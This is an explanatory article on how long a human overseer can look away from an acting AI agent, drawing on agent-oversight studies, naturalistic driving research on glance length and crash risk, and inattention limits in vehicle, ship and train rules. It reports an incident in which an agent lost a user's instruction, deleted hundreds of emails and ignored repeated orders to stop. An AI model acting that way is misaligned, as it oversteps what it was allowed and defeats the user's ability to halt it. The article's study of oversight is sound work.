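# How long a human overseer can look away from an acting AI agent

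## What an overseer does, and what counts as looking away

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools. It can run a command on a computer, edit a file, send a message or use a website, while a plain chatbot can only reply with text. Most agents consist of a large language model, the same kind of system that powers chatbots, inside ordinary software that carries out the actions the model chooses. People use agents to write and repair programs, sort email, deal with customers and look things up. Agents make mistakes, and a mistaken action can change something before anybody has read about it. Companies and regulators therefore usually want a person, called the overseer, to watch the agent and stop it when it goes wrong.

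Few overseers are specialists who do nothing else. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes human oversight as the ways in which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system, and notes that with agents most of this work falls to the user, who is also trying to get something done. So overseers look away. They answer a message, fetch a coffee, start other work, or click "yes" on a request they have not read. How long they can look away before it causes harm depends a good deal on what they were meant to be doing at the time.

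### One short task, step by step

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to fix a project's failing tests (small programs that check whether a larger one behaves as it should). According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent would probably run the tests to see which ones fail, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again to check the repair. A single action, such as one command or one request to an outside service, is a tool call. The agent uses the result of each call to choose the next, so the programmer cannot know the whole sequence beforehand. Longer tasks can take dozens of calls.

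A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it next stops. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a turn ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it. The test repair above would normally take one turn.

Most of those steps do little more than gather information. The edit changes a file, but Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the programmer can undo the edit. It saves no such copy of remote systems, such as databases or live websites. If the agent emptied a shared database as the quickest way to make a test pass, restoring the files would not bring the data back.

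Such actions seem to be rare. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls, Anthropic found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, typically emails to customers. The figure is rough because Anthropic's own model classified the calls, often without their surrounding context. It also averages over very different kinds of work. An agent that repairs code on one machine may take no irreversible actions all day, while one that answers customers takes one with every reply.

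### Approving, watching and reviewing

An overseer can step in before an agent's action, during it or afterwards. People also do useful work before the agent starts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, who described writing standing instructions, listing things the agent must never delete, and drafting a plan with it. This preparation is already done when the agent begins running, so lapses in attention can only affect the three kinds of intervention that come later.

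An overseer's first job is to approve actions. An approval prompt holds one action until the overseer allows or refuses it. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code's Manual mode requires approval for most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Our programmer would probably see one prompt for the first test run, another for the edit and a third for the second run. OpenAI's rival agent, Codex, can be configured to request approval before any command outside a trusted set, or only when it needs to go beyond the boundary the user has drawn.

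While a prompt is open, the action waits, so an overseer who goes to lunch loses only time. The lapse that matters here is approving a prompt without reading it, which takes less than a second. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. That number alone proves little, since most of the requests are for harmless, routine commands that should be approved. The same users' rejection of 39% of Claude Code's plans is more suggestive. People clearly can say no when they are reading, though they may also reject a plan over matters of taste that don't arise with a single command. Anthropic published both figures while arguing for a product that replaces the prompts, so its interpretation of them calls for some caution.

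That product, auto mode, hands most approvals to a second AI model, and since August 2026 Anthropic has been making it the default mode for new sessions. The change fits a wider view that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long, complicated chains of them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes this view and recommends a mix of checkpoints, monitoring and batch review, with closer human attention where an action is risky or hard to reverse. The overseer then answers fewer prompts and does more of the other two jobs.

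Watching means following the agent's log as it works and interrupting when something looks wrong. In Claude Code, the Escape key cancels the tool call in progress. The agent doesn't pause when the overseer stops watching, so a lapse is any stretch in which it keeps acting while the overseer's attention is elsewhere. Such lapses appear to be normal. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched their agents in real time, and skimmed when they did. The researchers suspect this was because the developers delegated small tasks that finished quickly, in which case watching so little would be fairly sensible. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company, and the interviews took place in the summer of 2025, so the findings are better evidence that the habit exists than of how common it is now.

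Reviewing is the job those developers talked about most. After the agent stops, the overseer reads the changed lines, runs the program, or has another AI system check the work. Claude Code has a mode for programmers who prefer to let the agent edit files freely and review the changes later. A late review does little harm as long as nobody has relied on the work yet. The overseer lapses by skipping the review or doing it so lightly that a fault gets through.

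A review cannot prevent an action that has already taken permanent effect. On this basis, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) makes the legal argument that agents capable of irreversible actions require some means of intervening in real time, including confirmation before high-impact steps and an undo function where one is technically possible.

One job also cannot fully replace another, because the overseer sees different things in each. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) states that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a later command. For example, an acceptable plan to "remove old test records" may be followed by a command that names the wrong folder.

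### Three kinds of lapse

The simplest lapse is absence. The overseer has left the room or fallen asleep, and will not respond to a question or an alarm on the screen.

In the second kind, the overseer is at hand but looking at something else. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed twelve regular users of AI. One described scrolling through YouTube while Codex worked. Another would give an agent its instructions, do something else, and come back to inspect the result. Researchers use the term "secondary task" for anything a person does alongside the task they are responsible for, such as scrolling through YouTube here. They call one continuous look, at the task or away from it, a "glance" and measure it in seconds.

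The third kind is harder to spot, since the overseer is looking at the screen but does not take in what matters. *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of overlooking car keys on a cluttered desk and missing a repeated word in a carefully proofread email. Research on driving separates the last two kinds of lapse in much the same way. *Temporal Dashboard Gaze Variance (TDGV) Changes for Measuring Cognitive Distraction While Driving* distinguishes visual distraction, when the driver's gaze is off the road, from cognitive distraction, when only the driver's mind is.

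Skilled people can also miss things in plain view. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews a well-known experiment in which radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules, which are small abnormal growths. The experimenters had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last set of scans. Twenty of the 24 radiologists missed it, and eye tracking showed that more than half of those twenty had looked directly at it.

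This failure to notice something fully visible but unexpected while attending to something else is called inattentional blindness. Hults and colleagues are strict about "unexpected", which matters for the comparison with agents because an overseer who knows that agents make mistakes is at least partly looking for them. The gorilla experiment still shows that looking at the right spot doesn't guarantee noticing what is there. An overseer who is checking whether the tests pass may well miss a deleted folder two lines further up.

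The closest evidence on agents comes from the second half of the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, a laboratory experiment with 36 people who could program in Python. They worked with a coding agent that sometimes produced code with a fault that the automatic checks did not catch. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen the error at once, because the balance should have been zero.

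Participants fixed the hidden fault in only 28 of 71 attempts, although they did some checking beyond the compulsory minimum in 65 of them. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at four or five out of five. The success rate does not generalize well, since it ranged from 8% to 75% depending on which fault the researchers had planted. The confidence is more worrying, because people who feel sure have no reason to check again.

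The amount of typing and mouse movement also did not separate those who found the fault from those who missed it. Successful attempts had a larger share of time with no typing, presumably because people were reading. Software that treated inactivity as absence would have flagged some of the people who found the fault.

### Four times that set the limit

Whether a lapse in attention does harm depends on four lengths of time. Suppose a cook puts a pan of milk on an electric hob and goes to answer the door. The time away, T, is how long the cook's attention is off the milk. The re-orientation time, r, is how long the returning cook takes to see that the milk is rising and find the right knob. The stop time, s, is the delay between the decision to stop something and the moment it stops. Here, the milk keeps rising for a little while because the hotplate stays hot after the cook turns it off.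 The time to irreversible harm, h, runs from the first visible sign of trouble, when the foam begins to lift, to the point of no return, when the milk goes over the rim. Roughly, the cook is safe when T + r + s is less than h.

The cook controls only T. With an agent, r depends largely on how easily a returning overseer can understand what has happened, s on the stop control, and h on what the agent has permission to access. If an action requires approval, h starts only when somebody approves it.

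In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a weblog, reproduced her account and a screenshot of the conversation. The inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its record of the conversation, and it lost her original instruction. At 6:00 in the evening she asked what was going on. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, and at 6:02 and 6:03 she ordered it to stop, but it carried on. She could not halt it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. According to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a public register of AI incidents, the agent deleted hundreds of emails.

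Going by the message times, Yue needed about a minute to understand what was happening, so r was short. Her first and last orders to stop were a minute or two apart, and running to the computer took more time. h is harder to estimate, since mail in a trash folder can often be recovered and purged mail cannot. Still, nothing suggests that a long absence caused the damage. She was at her phone, had noticed the problem and was giving the right orders while the agent kept deleting mail.

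### Why drivers are the first comparison

The evidence so far on lapses by people who oversee AI agents comes largely from interviews, small experiments and companies' usage data. The evidence on drivers is much stronger, because researchers have filmed drivers' lapses, timed them and matched them to crashes.

In naturalistic driving research, volunteers drive their own cars as usual, with recording equipment on board. The largest such study, according to *The Impact of Line-of-Sight and Connected Vehicle Technology*, followed 3,542 American drivers over more than 5.5 million trips. In *Association of Photopic and Mesopic Contrast Sensitivity in older drivers*, which used the same approach, four cameras filmed the road ahead, the view to the rear, the driver's face and the view over the driver's shoulder, while other sensors recorded position and acceleration. When the sensors registered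 a sudden change in the car's speed or position, trained analysts reviewed the video.

Recordings of everyday driving let researchers see where a driver was looking in the seconds before a crash, without relying on what the driver remembers or will admit. *Driver crash risk factors and prevalence evaluation using naturalistic driving data*, by Dingus, Guo and colleagues, draws on 905 crashes that involved injury or property damage. Virginia Tech's *Researchers determine driver risks using large-scale, crash-only naturalistic database* (2016) notes that putting on makeup and following too closely, which had been considered serious risks, hardly featured in the crashes. The familiar warning against looking away from the road for more than two seconds is also based on recordings of this kind.

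The two-second figure comes from driving, and there is no reason to expect the same number for a software agent working in an inbox. A car on the road does not pause for the driver's approval, and a driver who looks up too late cannot undo a crash. An agent works in separate steps, many of which the overseer can hold back or reverse, but it may take several of them while the overseer is still reading about the first.

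## What glances off the road do to crash risk

The two-second figure goes back to the 100-Car Study, in which researchers at Virginia Tech filmed 241 people during their normal driving in and around Washington, DC, for about a year. Over nearly two million miles, the drivers had 82 crashes and 761 near-crashes. Researchers have reanalyzed the recordings several times since.

For *The Impact of Driver Inattention on Near-Crash/Crash Risk* (Klauer, Dingus and colleagues, 2006), analysts classified the events that the cars' sensors had flagged. They counted any contact that measurably transferred energy as a crash, whatever the speed, so the 82 crashes include minor bumps. A near-crash was an event in which somebody had to brake or swerve close to the vehicle's limits. The study's glossary describes this as "a subjective judgment".

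### Turning video into an odds ratio

The researchers compared where drivers looked in the seconds before crashes and near-crashes with where they looked during ordinary driving. For the ordinary driving, they took 20,000 six-second clips and worked out where the driver was looking in 5,000 of them. They needed this comparison because looking away before a quarter of crashes would be little evidence of danger if drivers also looked away in a quarter of their uneventful driving.

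The result is an odds ratio, which is the odds of an exposure, such as a long glance, before crashes divided by its odds in ordinary driving. In an invented example, 50 of 200 crashes follow a long glance and 150 do not, so the odds are 50 to 150, or one third. Of 1,000 ordinary clips, 100 contain a long glance and 900 do not, so the odds are 100 to 900, or one ninth. The odds ratio is one third divided by one ninth, or 3.

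Odds ratio = (50 ÷ 150) ÷ (100 ÷ 900) = 3

An odds ratio of 1 would mean that long glances are as common before crashes as at other times, and a ratio below 1 would mean that they are less common. Because crashes are so rare, a ratio of 3 means that a crash is about three times as likely in a few seconds with a long glance as in a few seconds without one. The ratio doesn't measure how likely a crash is to begin with, and the tripled chance is still tiny. Researchers like the measure because it doesn't depend on how many ordinary clips they choose to examine. If they doubled the ordinary clips in the example, to 200 with a long glance and 1,800 without, the ratio would still be 3.

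When crashes are few, chance can greatly affect the odds ratio. In the example, the 95% confidence interval, which is the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 2.0 to 4.4. With a tenth as many crashes (5 after a long glance and 15 not), the odds ratio would still be 3, but the interval would run from 1.1 to 8.4. If an interval includes 1, the data are compatible with no effect. Researchers count near-crashes mainly because the additional events narrow the interval. The 100-Car drivers had about nine near-crashes for every crash.

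### Two seconds in total

In their 2006 analysis, Klauer and colleagues found that drivers who looked away from the road ahead for a total of more than two seconds in a six-second period had at least twice the risk of a crash or near-crash. They found no significant increase below two seconds. Three glances of 0.7 seconds each within the six seconds would exceed this limit.

Four years later, much the same team made a stricter comparison. *An Analysis of Driver Inattention Using a Case-Crossover Approach On 100-Car Data* (Klauer, Guo and colleagues, 2010) compared each crash or near-crash with clips of the same driver's ordinary driving at a similar time of day, on the same day of the week and at a similar distance from a junction. Looking off the road for two seconds or more within six seconds had an odds ratio of 1.6 (confidence interval 1.3 to 2.0), compared with 2.1 (1.7 to 2.8) using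 the earlier, unmatched clips.

The drop probably occurs because some people are riskier drivers for several reasons at once. If 19-year-old drivers look at their phones more than 50-year-olds do, and also follow the car in front too closely, they will account for many of the crashes and many of the long glances. An unmatched comparison will then overstate the harm from glances by including some of the harm caused by close following. Comparing each driver with themselves removes most of that problem.

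I would not lean too hard on the difference, though.

The two intervals overlap, so chance may account for part of the difference. The 2006 team had also already made some allowance for risky drivers by taking ordinary clips from each vehicle in proportion to its share of recorded events. A vehicle with 3% of the events supplied 3% of the clips, and vehicles with no events supplied none. Matching can also raise an estimate, as it did for drowsy driving, where the odds ratio rose from 4.2 to 38.7.

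The drop also did not appear in newer recordings. The National Academies' *Analysis of Naturalistic Driving Study Data* (2014) repeated both calculations on crashes and near-crashes from the second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2), the study of 3,542 American drivers described above. The odds ratio was 2.1 with the matched clips and 2.0 with the random ones. An increase of 50% to 100% seems a fair reading of all four numbers.

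### One long glance or several short ones

A driver who looks down four times for 0.6 seconds each and a driver who looks down once for 2.4 seconds spend the same total time looking away from the road. But the first driver sees the road three times in between and never looks away for more than 0.6 seconds at a time. If the car ahead brakes, the second driver may not notice for more than two seconds.

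Liang and colleagues (2012), in *How Dangerous Is Looking Away From the Road?*, tested which aspects of a driver's glances best predict crashes and near-crashes. They ran 24 algorithms on the 100-Car recordings, using different combinations of the length of the current glance, the driver's earlier glances, and where the driver was looking. Algorithms that used the length of the current glance predicted better than those that used the earlier glances. Giving extra weight to longer glances, or to glances in particular directions, made little difference.

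The clearest numbers come from a study of teenagers, *Distracted Driving and Risk of Road Crashes Among Novice and Experienced Drivers* (Klauer, Guo, Simons-Morton and colleagues, 2014). The researchers put cameras and sensors in 42 cars within two weeks of the young drivers getting their licenses and recorded for 18 months. For each crash or near-crash, they examined the period from five seconds before it began to one second after. They compared these periods with random clips of ordinary driving, using a statistical model that allowed for differences between drivers.

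| Time off the road | Odds ratio, single longest glance | Odds ratio, total time |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 second | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| More than 2 seconds | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| More than 3 seconds | 6.0 | 2.6 |
| More than 4 seconds | 7.2 | 3.5 |
| More than 5 seconds | 8.9 | 5.9 |

The odds ratios in both columns rise with each threshold, and the ratio for the single longest glance is always the higher of the two. Neither column shows a boundary at two seconds. Each row compares everything above its threshold with everything below, so the second row groups a 2.1-second glance with a six-second one and puts a 1.9-second glance in the safer group. The odds ratio of 3.8 is therefore an average over all glances longer than two seconds, and a glance just over two seconds is probably less dangerous than that.

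The National Academies' *Teen Driving Performance Associated with Distraction, ADHD, and Other Risk Factors* (2025) found a similar gap between the two measures, with an odds ratio of 4.96 for a single glance of two seconds or more and 2.91 for two seconds or more in total. It gives the same explanation as above, that a driver who glances back picks up some information about the road, even if it is too little. It also warns that fixed whole-second thresholds may oversimplify the relationship.

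### A glance and a closing gap

The risk of a glance depends on more than its length, because a three-second glance on an empty road usually ends without incident. When Virginia Tech (2006) published the 100-Car results, it pointed out that drivers often cannot predict when it is safe to look away, since the situation can change too abruptly for them to react. The SHRP 2 analysis of 2014 made this observation measurable.

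The analysis covered only cases in which a driver hit, or nearly hit, the vehicle in front. It included fewer than fifty crashes and a larger number of near-crashes. For each case, the researchers plotted where the driver was looking during the last twelve seconds. In the crashes, drivers looked away from the road more and more until about a second and a half before impact, when they quickly looked back.

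They then divided the twelve seconds into short windows and found that the one that mattered most ran from three seconds to one second before the crash (or, in a near-crash, before the vehicles came closest to colliding). The National Academies give an odds ratio of 5.9 for a driver who looked away throughout those two seconds, compared with one who looked ahead throughout. Glances in the final second were a poor predictor because most drivers had looked up by then, although it was too late.

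Earlier glances could also have raised the risk, for instance by leaving the driver with an outdated picture of the traffic. The researchers tested this by adding each earlier window to the prediction. They compared the results using the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalizes extra parameters. Lower scores are better, and differences of less than 2 mean little. The three-to-one-second window scored 320.4 by itself, and adding an earlier window did not improve on that, so the effect of looking away from the road did not seem to accumulate.

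The best prediction combined three measures:

- the share of time the driver looked away between three seconds and one second before the crash
- the length of the driver's off-road glances over the twelve seconds (the text describes this as the average length, while the table of results labels it as the maximum)
- an estimate of the driver's uncertainty about the road, which grows while the driver looks away and shrinks when the driver looks back

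Together these scored 317.1, which is better than the first measure alone, though not by much.

This is compatible with the 2010 reanalysis, which urged designers of in-car displays to limit the total time a task takes a driver's eyes off the road. More time looking away gives more opportunities for something to go wrong during a glance, even if earlier glances don't make the last one riskier.

The next analysis compared the timing of each glance with the movement of the car in front. Most drivers who crashed had looked away just before the gap began to close, when the car in front was not yet slowing down, and looked back too late to avoid the collision. In many cases the car in front hid a queue forming further ahead, so looking away would have seemed safe.

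How quickly the situation changes matters as much as how long the driver looks away. In a hypothetical example, two cars are traveling 20 meters apart at 20 meters per second (about 45 miles per hour). The driver behind looks away for two seconds, just as the car in front starts to brake.

- If the front car slows gently, losing 2 meters per second every second, the gap shrinks to 16 meters and the cars are closing at 4 meters per second. At that speed, the driver has four seconds before impact.
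- If it brakes hard, losing 7 meters per second every second, the gap shrinks to 6 meters and the cars are closing at 14 meters per second. The driver has less than half a second.

A short glance off the road can lead to a crash if the gap to the vehicle ahead closes fast, and a long one can do so even if the gap closes slowly. The National Academies call this a "perfect mismatch" between the glance and the rate at which the situation changes.

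Most of the crashes in the sample followed glances shorter than two seconds. This is because drivers take far more short glances than long ones, so a short glance is more likely to coincide with sudden braking, not because short glances are more dangerous. Eliminating every glance over two seconds would therefore leave most of these crashes unprevented. Keeping a greater distance would help more, since drivers who looked away almost never crashed if they were more than two seconds behind the car in front when their last glance began.

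In the same recordings, counting near-crashes along with crashes lowers the estimated risk. For the share of time that drivers looked away around the moment the trouble started, the National Academies give an odds ratio of 13.2 for crashes and 2.8 for near-crashes. The combined figure is 3.6, because near-crashes are much more numerous. In many near-crashes, the driver presumably avoided a collision because they were looking at the road. Including near-crashes makes the estimate steadier but probably too low for actual collisions, though the 13.2 has a very wide margin of error. The sample contained no high-speed impacts, so it is unclear how far these results apply to fatal crashes.

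### Roads and junctions

If looking away is dangerous because things can change suddenly, the same glance should be riskier where sudden changes are more common. Han, Guo and Klauer (2023) tested this with the SHRP 2 recordings in *In-depth Analysis of Crash Risk Associated with Eyes-off-road Duration*. They compared the longest single glance in a six-second window with glances of under two seconds.

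On highways without traffic signals, where vehicles join and leave only by ramps, a glance of two to three seconds had an odds ratio of 2.5 for a crash. On all other roads, which have pedestrians, cyclists and turning cars, the odds ratio was 7.2, and it rose to 18.7 for glances of three to four seconds.

The odds ratio for long glances was also higher at junctions. Away from highways, a glance of two to three seconds had an odds ratio of 2.7 on a straight stretch of road, 4.9 for drivers going straight through a junction and 22.7 for drivers turning at one. The order is plausible, but the last figure is unreliable. Only 0.3% of the ordinary clips of drivers turning contained a glance longer than two seconds. There were a few hundred of these ordinary clips, so that is probably one or two clips. A couple more would have cut the odds ratio sharply.

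Han and colleagues also looked for points where the risk begins to rise faster, and found them at 2.7 and 3.7 seconds for junctions. These estimates are not much more certain, because the confidence intervals were too wide to draw on the chart. When the researchers reweighted the data to reflect a different mix of crashes, the risk already rose considerably at 1.6 seconds.

Drivers looked off the road at some point in the window before 29% of crashes, compared with 19% of ordinary clips. In most crashes, the driver had not looked off the road during that window, which limits how much of the problem these glances can explain. Looking at mirrors, side windows or the instrument panel counted as looking at the road.

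### Mirrors, conversations and the choice of moment

The estimated risk of glancing away depends heavily on whether glances at mirrors count as off-road. In the 2006 analysis, Klauer and colleagues put glances at the mirrors, blind spots and instrument panel in a separate category and found an odds ratio of 0.45, meaning that drivers were less likely to be making these glances before a crash or near-crash than in ordinary driving.

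The researchers were not surprised, since people who check their mirrors are generally alert. Mirror checks may therefore be partly a sign of a careful driver and only partly a cause of safety. The SHRP 2 analysis suggests a more direct benefit. Drivers tend to time driving-related glances to the traffic and keep them closer to the road ahead, so they are more likely to notice a looming car in their peripheral vision. Even so, the 2006 team considered scanning safe only if the driver looked back at the road ahead in under two seconds.

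No SHRP 2 driver in the rear-end sample crashed while talking on a phone, and the odds ratio for crashes and near-crashes together was 0.1. The National Academies think that drivers on a call may spend less time on riskier activities, such as texting or handling objects in the car, and direct more of their off-road glances at mirrors and windows. They caution that phone conversations could well increase other kinds of crash, for example by making a driver miss a red light.

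Texting had an odds ratio of 5.6, and where drivers were looking did not fully explain it. The researchers suspect that mental load contributes. If so, some of these drivers were looking at the road without taking it in, just as the radiologists looked straight at the gorilla without noticing it.

A deeper limitation is that these drivers chose when to look away. The rarity of long glances during turns suggests that they mostly chose well. An odds ratio from everyday driving therefore describes glances that seemed safe to the driver, and a glance at a random moment would probably be more dangerous. Experience seems to improve the choice. In the 2014 comparison by Klauer and colleagues, reaching for an object other than a phone had an odds ratio of 7.8 for new drivers and 1.2 for experienced ones, and the latter figure was compatible with no added risk.

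### What "two seconds" means

Rules for in-car devices have since adopted two seconds as a limit, but the evidence doesn't show that human attention has a threshold there. Risk rises with the length of a glance. It is already somewhat higher after one second among new drivers, and it keeps rising well past two. Two seconds is a convenient round number, at about the point where studies of this size can distinguish the added risk from chance.

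In ordinary driving clips from roads other than highways, Han and colleagues counted a glance away from the road of two seconds or more about once every three minutes. Nearly all ended harmlessly because nothing changed while the driver was looking away.

The number is small because traffic goes wrong quickly. In the SHRP 2 rear-end events, the brake lights of the car in front mostly came on between one and five seconds before the crash. That interval has to cover the rest of the glance, the time the driver needs to understand the scene, and the time the car needs to slow down. In the terms used for the pan of milk, h is a few seconds at most, r and s use up much of it, and very little remains for T.

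## Time limits on inattention in rules and devices

Regulators and engineers have set numerical limits on how long drivers and other operators can be inattentive. Most of these limits are longer than two seconds, and the one for ships is measured in minutes. Some cap a single look away, while others cap how long a machine may run without a sign that anyone is in charge.

### Screens that drivers use on the move

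The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has "nonbinding, voluntary" guidelines for designers of built-in electronic devices in cars (NHTSA, 2013). They recommend that a task on a device take the driver's eyes off the road for no more than two seconds at a time and twelve seconds in total (Autoblog, 2013). They also recommend that devices block some activities, such as typing a text message, unless the car is in park.

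Nothing in the car measures the driver's glances. The manufacturer tests the design beforehand, and one of the two test methods uses 24 people of mixed ages in a driving simulator. A task passes if at least 21 of them meet each of these conditions:

- no more than 15% of the person's glances away from the road last longer than two seconds
- the person's average glance lasts two seconds or less
- the person's glances add up to twelve seconds or less

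The two-second limit therefore allows some longer glances. If somebody needs ten glances to enter an address, fifteen percent of ten is 1.5, which the testers round up to two, so two glances may last longer than two seconds. A person who takes eight glances of 0.8 seconds and two of 2.8 seconds passes, because the total is exactly twelve seconds. The other method uses goggles that alternately open and close for 1.5 seconds, and the person must finish the task within twelve seconds of open time.

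The two-second figure comes from the crash research described above, but NHTSA based the twelve-second figure on measurements of how long people looked away while tuning a car radio by hand, the most distracting task it was prepared to accept. The twelve-second figure therefore reflects a judgment about what drivers already do and society tolerates.

### A warning that depends on speed

The EU requires cars to have a camera-based system that warns drivers when they look for too long at the lower part of the cabin, roughly the lap, knees and footwell. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/...* (2023) set the limit at 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or above and six seconds between 20 and 50 km/h. Either limit can be 1.5 seconds longer in conditions that are difficult for the system. The driver gets a visual warning and one that is heard or felt, and both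 may intensify, but the car does not slow down. The driver can switch the warning off until the next start.

This requirement has applied since 7 July 2024, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590* (2023). In March 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted a regulation based on it, which GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2025) lists as UN Regulation 183.

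Under the two speed bands, a car at 50 km/h covers about 49 meters within its 3.5-second limit, while a car at 49 km/h, probably in a town, covers about 82 meters within its six-second limit. In *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*, Mütze (2024) of the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads, argues that the shorter limit should apply at town speeds, where cyclists and children are more likely to be present. The crash data support this argument, since the risk from a long glance was higher on ordinary roads than on highways.

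He also complains that the system need not detect a driver staring at the dashboard, where the touchscreen usually is. The annexes list the touchscreen among the places to test, but only if it is low enough to fall within the monitored area, so a carmaker can leave a high-mounted screen out of the tests.

The European Commission's preparatory study for the rule cited the 100-Car research on glances, so the people who prepared it knew the evidence on shorter glances. There is a reasonable case for warning drivers only after risk has begun to rise. An alarm set to two seconds could sound about twenty times an hour at the rate of long glances that Han and colleagues counted on non-highway roads. It would nearly always sound when nothing was wrong, and many drivers would presumably switch it off. This justifies some delay, but not a longer delay in town than elsewhere.

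### When the car steers and the driver watches

UN Regulation 171 covers systems that steer the car and control its speed while the driver remains responsible. It applies in the EU but not in the United States. Mütze notes that under the older UN rules, the system checked only whether the driver was holding the wheel, and could take about a minute to switch itself off after the driver let go.

The newer regulation requires the system to monitor both hands and gaze. The UN's original text sets the latest permitted time for each step once the driver looks away from the areas relevant to driving. The dashboard does not count as one of them. For a car traveling above 10 km/h, the steps add up as follows:

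- By 5 seconds, the system asks the driver to look at the road.
- By 8 seconds, it repeats the request more strongly, with a sound or vibration.
- By 13 seconds, it tells the driver to take over the steering.
- By 18 seconds, if the driver still does not respond, the car starts bringing itself to a safe stop.

The system must also prompt the driver to put their hands back on the wheel after five seconds off it, or after ten if it can confirm that the driver is watching the road.

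Amendments that became binding on 26 September 2025 allow drivers on motorways to keep their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h (United Nations, 2025), but shorten the time they can look away as speed rises. The first warning comes after five seconds at speeds up to 60 km/h, and this limit falls steadily to 3.5 seconds at 130 km/h (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025). The car still travels farther before the warning at 130 km/h, about 126 meters compared with 83 at 60 km/h. A driver who ignores the warnings until the car starts its safe stop cannot use the system again for at least 30 minutes.

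The five-second limit has a weak basis. According to Mütze, the negotiators arrived at it by "simplification", adding the EU rule's 3.5 seconds to the 1.5 extra seconds meant for exceptional conditions. His criticism that this made the exception the norm is fair. He would prefer 3.5 seconds, or better still two, which he describes as the scientifically safe limit. That overstates the science, because risk does not suddenly start at two seconds.

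There also seems to be little data on whether the limits work. At a UN working party in January 2026, the Chinese delegate asked whether anyone had evaluated the safety of the earlier versions of the rules before amending them, and Norway's delegate asked something similar. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) records the reply that the amendments each added new uses and were not responses to safety failings. The chair said the working party would welcome safety data from any delegation. The UN forum adopted another set of amendments in June, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026).

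### When the car drives itself

UN Regulation 157 covers cars that drive themselves within a lane, on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists and with a barrier between the two directions of traffic. While the system is on, the driver may watch something on the car's own display. The regulation doesn't limit how long the driver can look away, because the system has to brake for a stopping car or an obstacle without the driver's help.

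The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) text still requires the driver to be available. If the system hasn't detected at least two signs of availability in the past 30 seconds, such as blinking and a deliberate head movement, it treats the driver as unavailable and gives a warning. If the driver doesn't respond within 15 seconds, the system issues a demand for the driver to take over. Leaving the seat for more than a second also triggers this demand.

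The system also demands a handover when it reaches something it cannot handle, and the car keeps driving during the demand. The demand must become more insistent within four seconds. The car may not begin its safe stop until ten seconds after the demand started, unless there is a severe failure, in which case it may begin at once. For a planned event, such as the end of the suitable road, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before the event even if the driver never reacts.

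At 130 km/h, the car travels about 360 meters in those ten seconds. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², the regulation's normal maximum, it needs another nine seconds and 163 meters to stop. The ten seconds don't have to be enough for every driver to take over, because the car is supposed to stop by itself if the driver doesn't. Manufacturers must provide documented evidence for the 30-second availability window.

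GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* describes a 2025 supplement that dealt mainly with lane changes and the system's status after a restart. In June 2026 the forum also adopted UN Regulation 185, which covers automated driving systems across many more types of vehicle, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

### Ships and trains

A ship's bridge watch alarm guards against an officer who has fallen asleep, collapsed or left the bridge. The International Maritime Organization's 2002 performance standard lets the ship's master set a quiet period of 3 to 12 minutes. When the period ends, a light flashes on the bridge. If nobody presses a reset button, an alarm sounds on the bridge 15 seconds later. After another 15 seconds, an alarm sounds where the master or a backup officer is, and 90 seconds later it reaches other crew members who could take over. With the longest setting, 14 minutes can pass between the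 last press and the last alarm. Larger ships may allow more time before the final stage, so that the backup officer can reach the bridge.

Train drivers have to show they are present much more often. The EU's technical specification for locomotives and passenger trains requires a device that detects driver inactivity over an interval of 5 to 60 seconds. The usual German version has a pedal that the driver holds down and must briefly release at least every 30 seconds. If the driver doesn't, a lamp lights, a warning sounds 2.5 seconds later, and after another 2.5 seconds the train brakes automatically. Neither the ship standard nor the train specification cites accident data for its interval.

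### Whether the limits follow the process

A sensible limit depends on how quickly things can go wrong and whether something safe happens if the person fails to respond. The table compares the main limits.

| Rule or device | What it checks | Time before the first response | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA guidelines | Glances in a design test | 2 seconds a glance, 12 seconds a task | The design fails the test |
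| EU distraction warning | Gaze toward the lower cabin | 3.5 seconds from 50 km/h; 6 seconds from 20 km/h | Warnings only |
| UN Regulation 171, gaze | Gaze away from areas relevant to driving | 5 seconds; down to 3.5 seconds in hands-off driving | Stronger warnings, then a safe stop |
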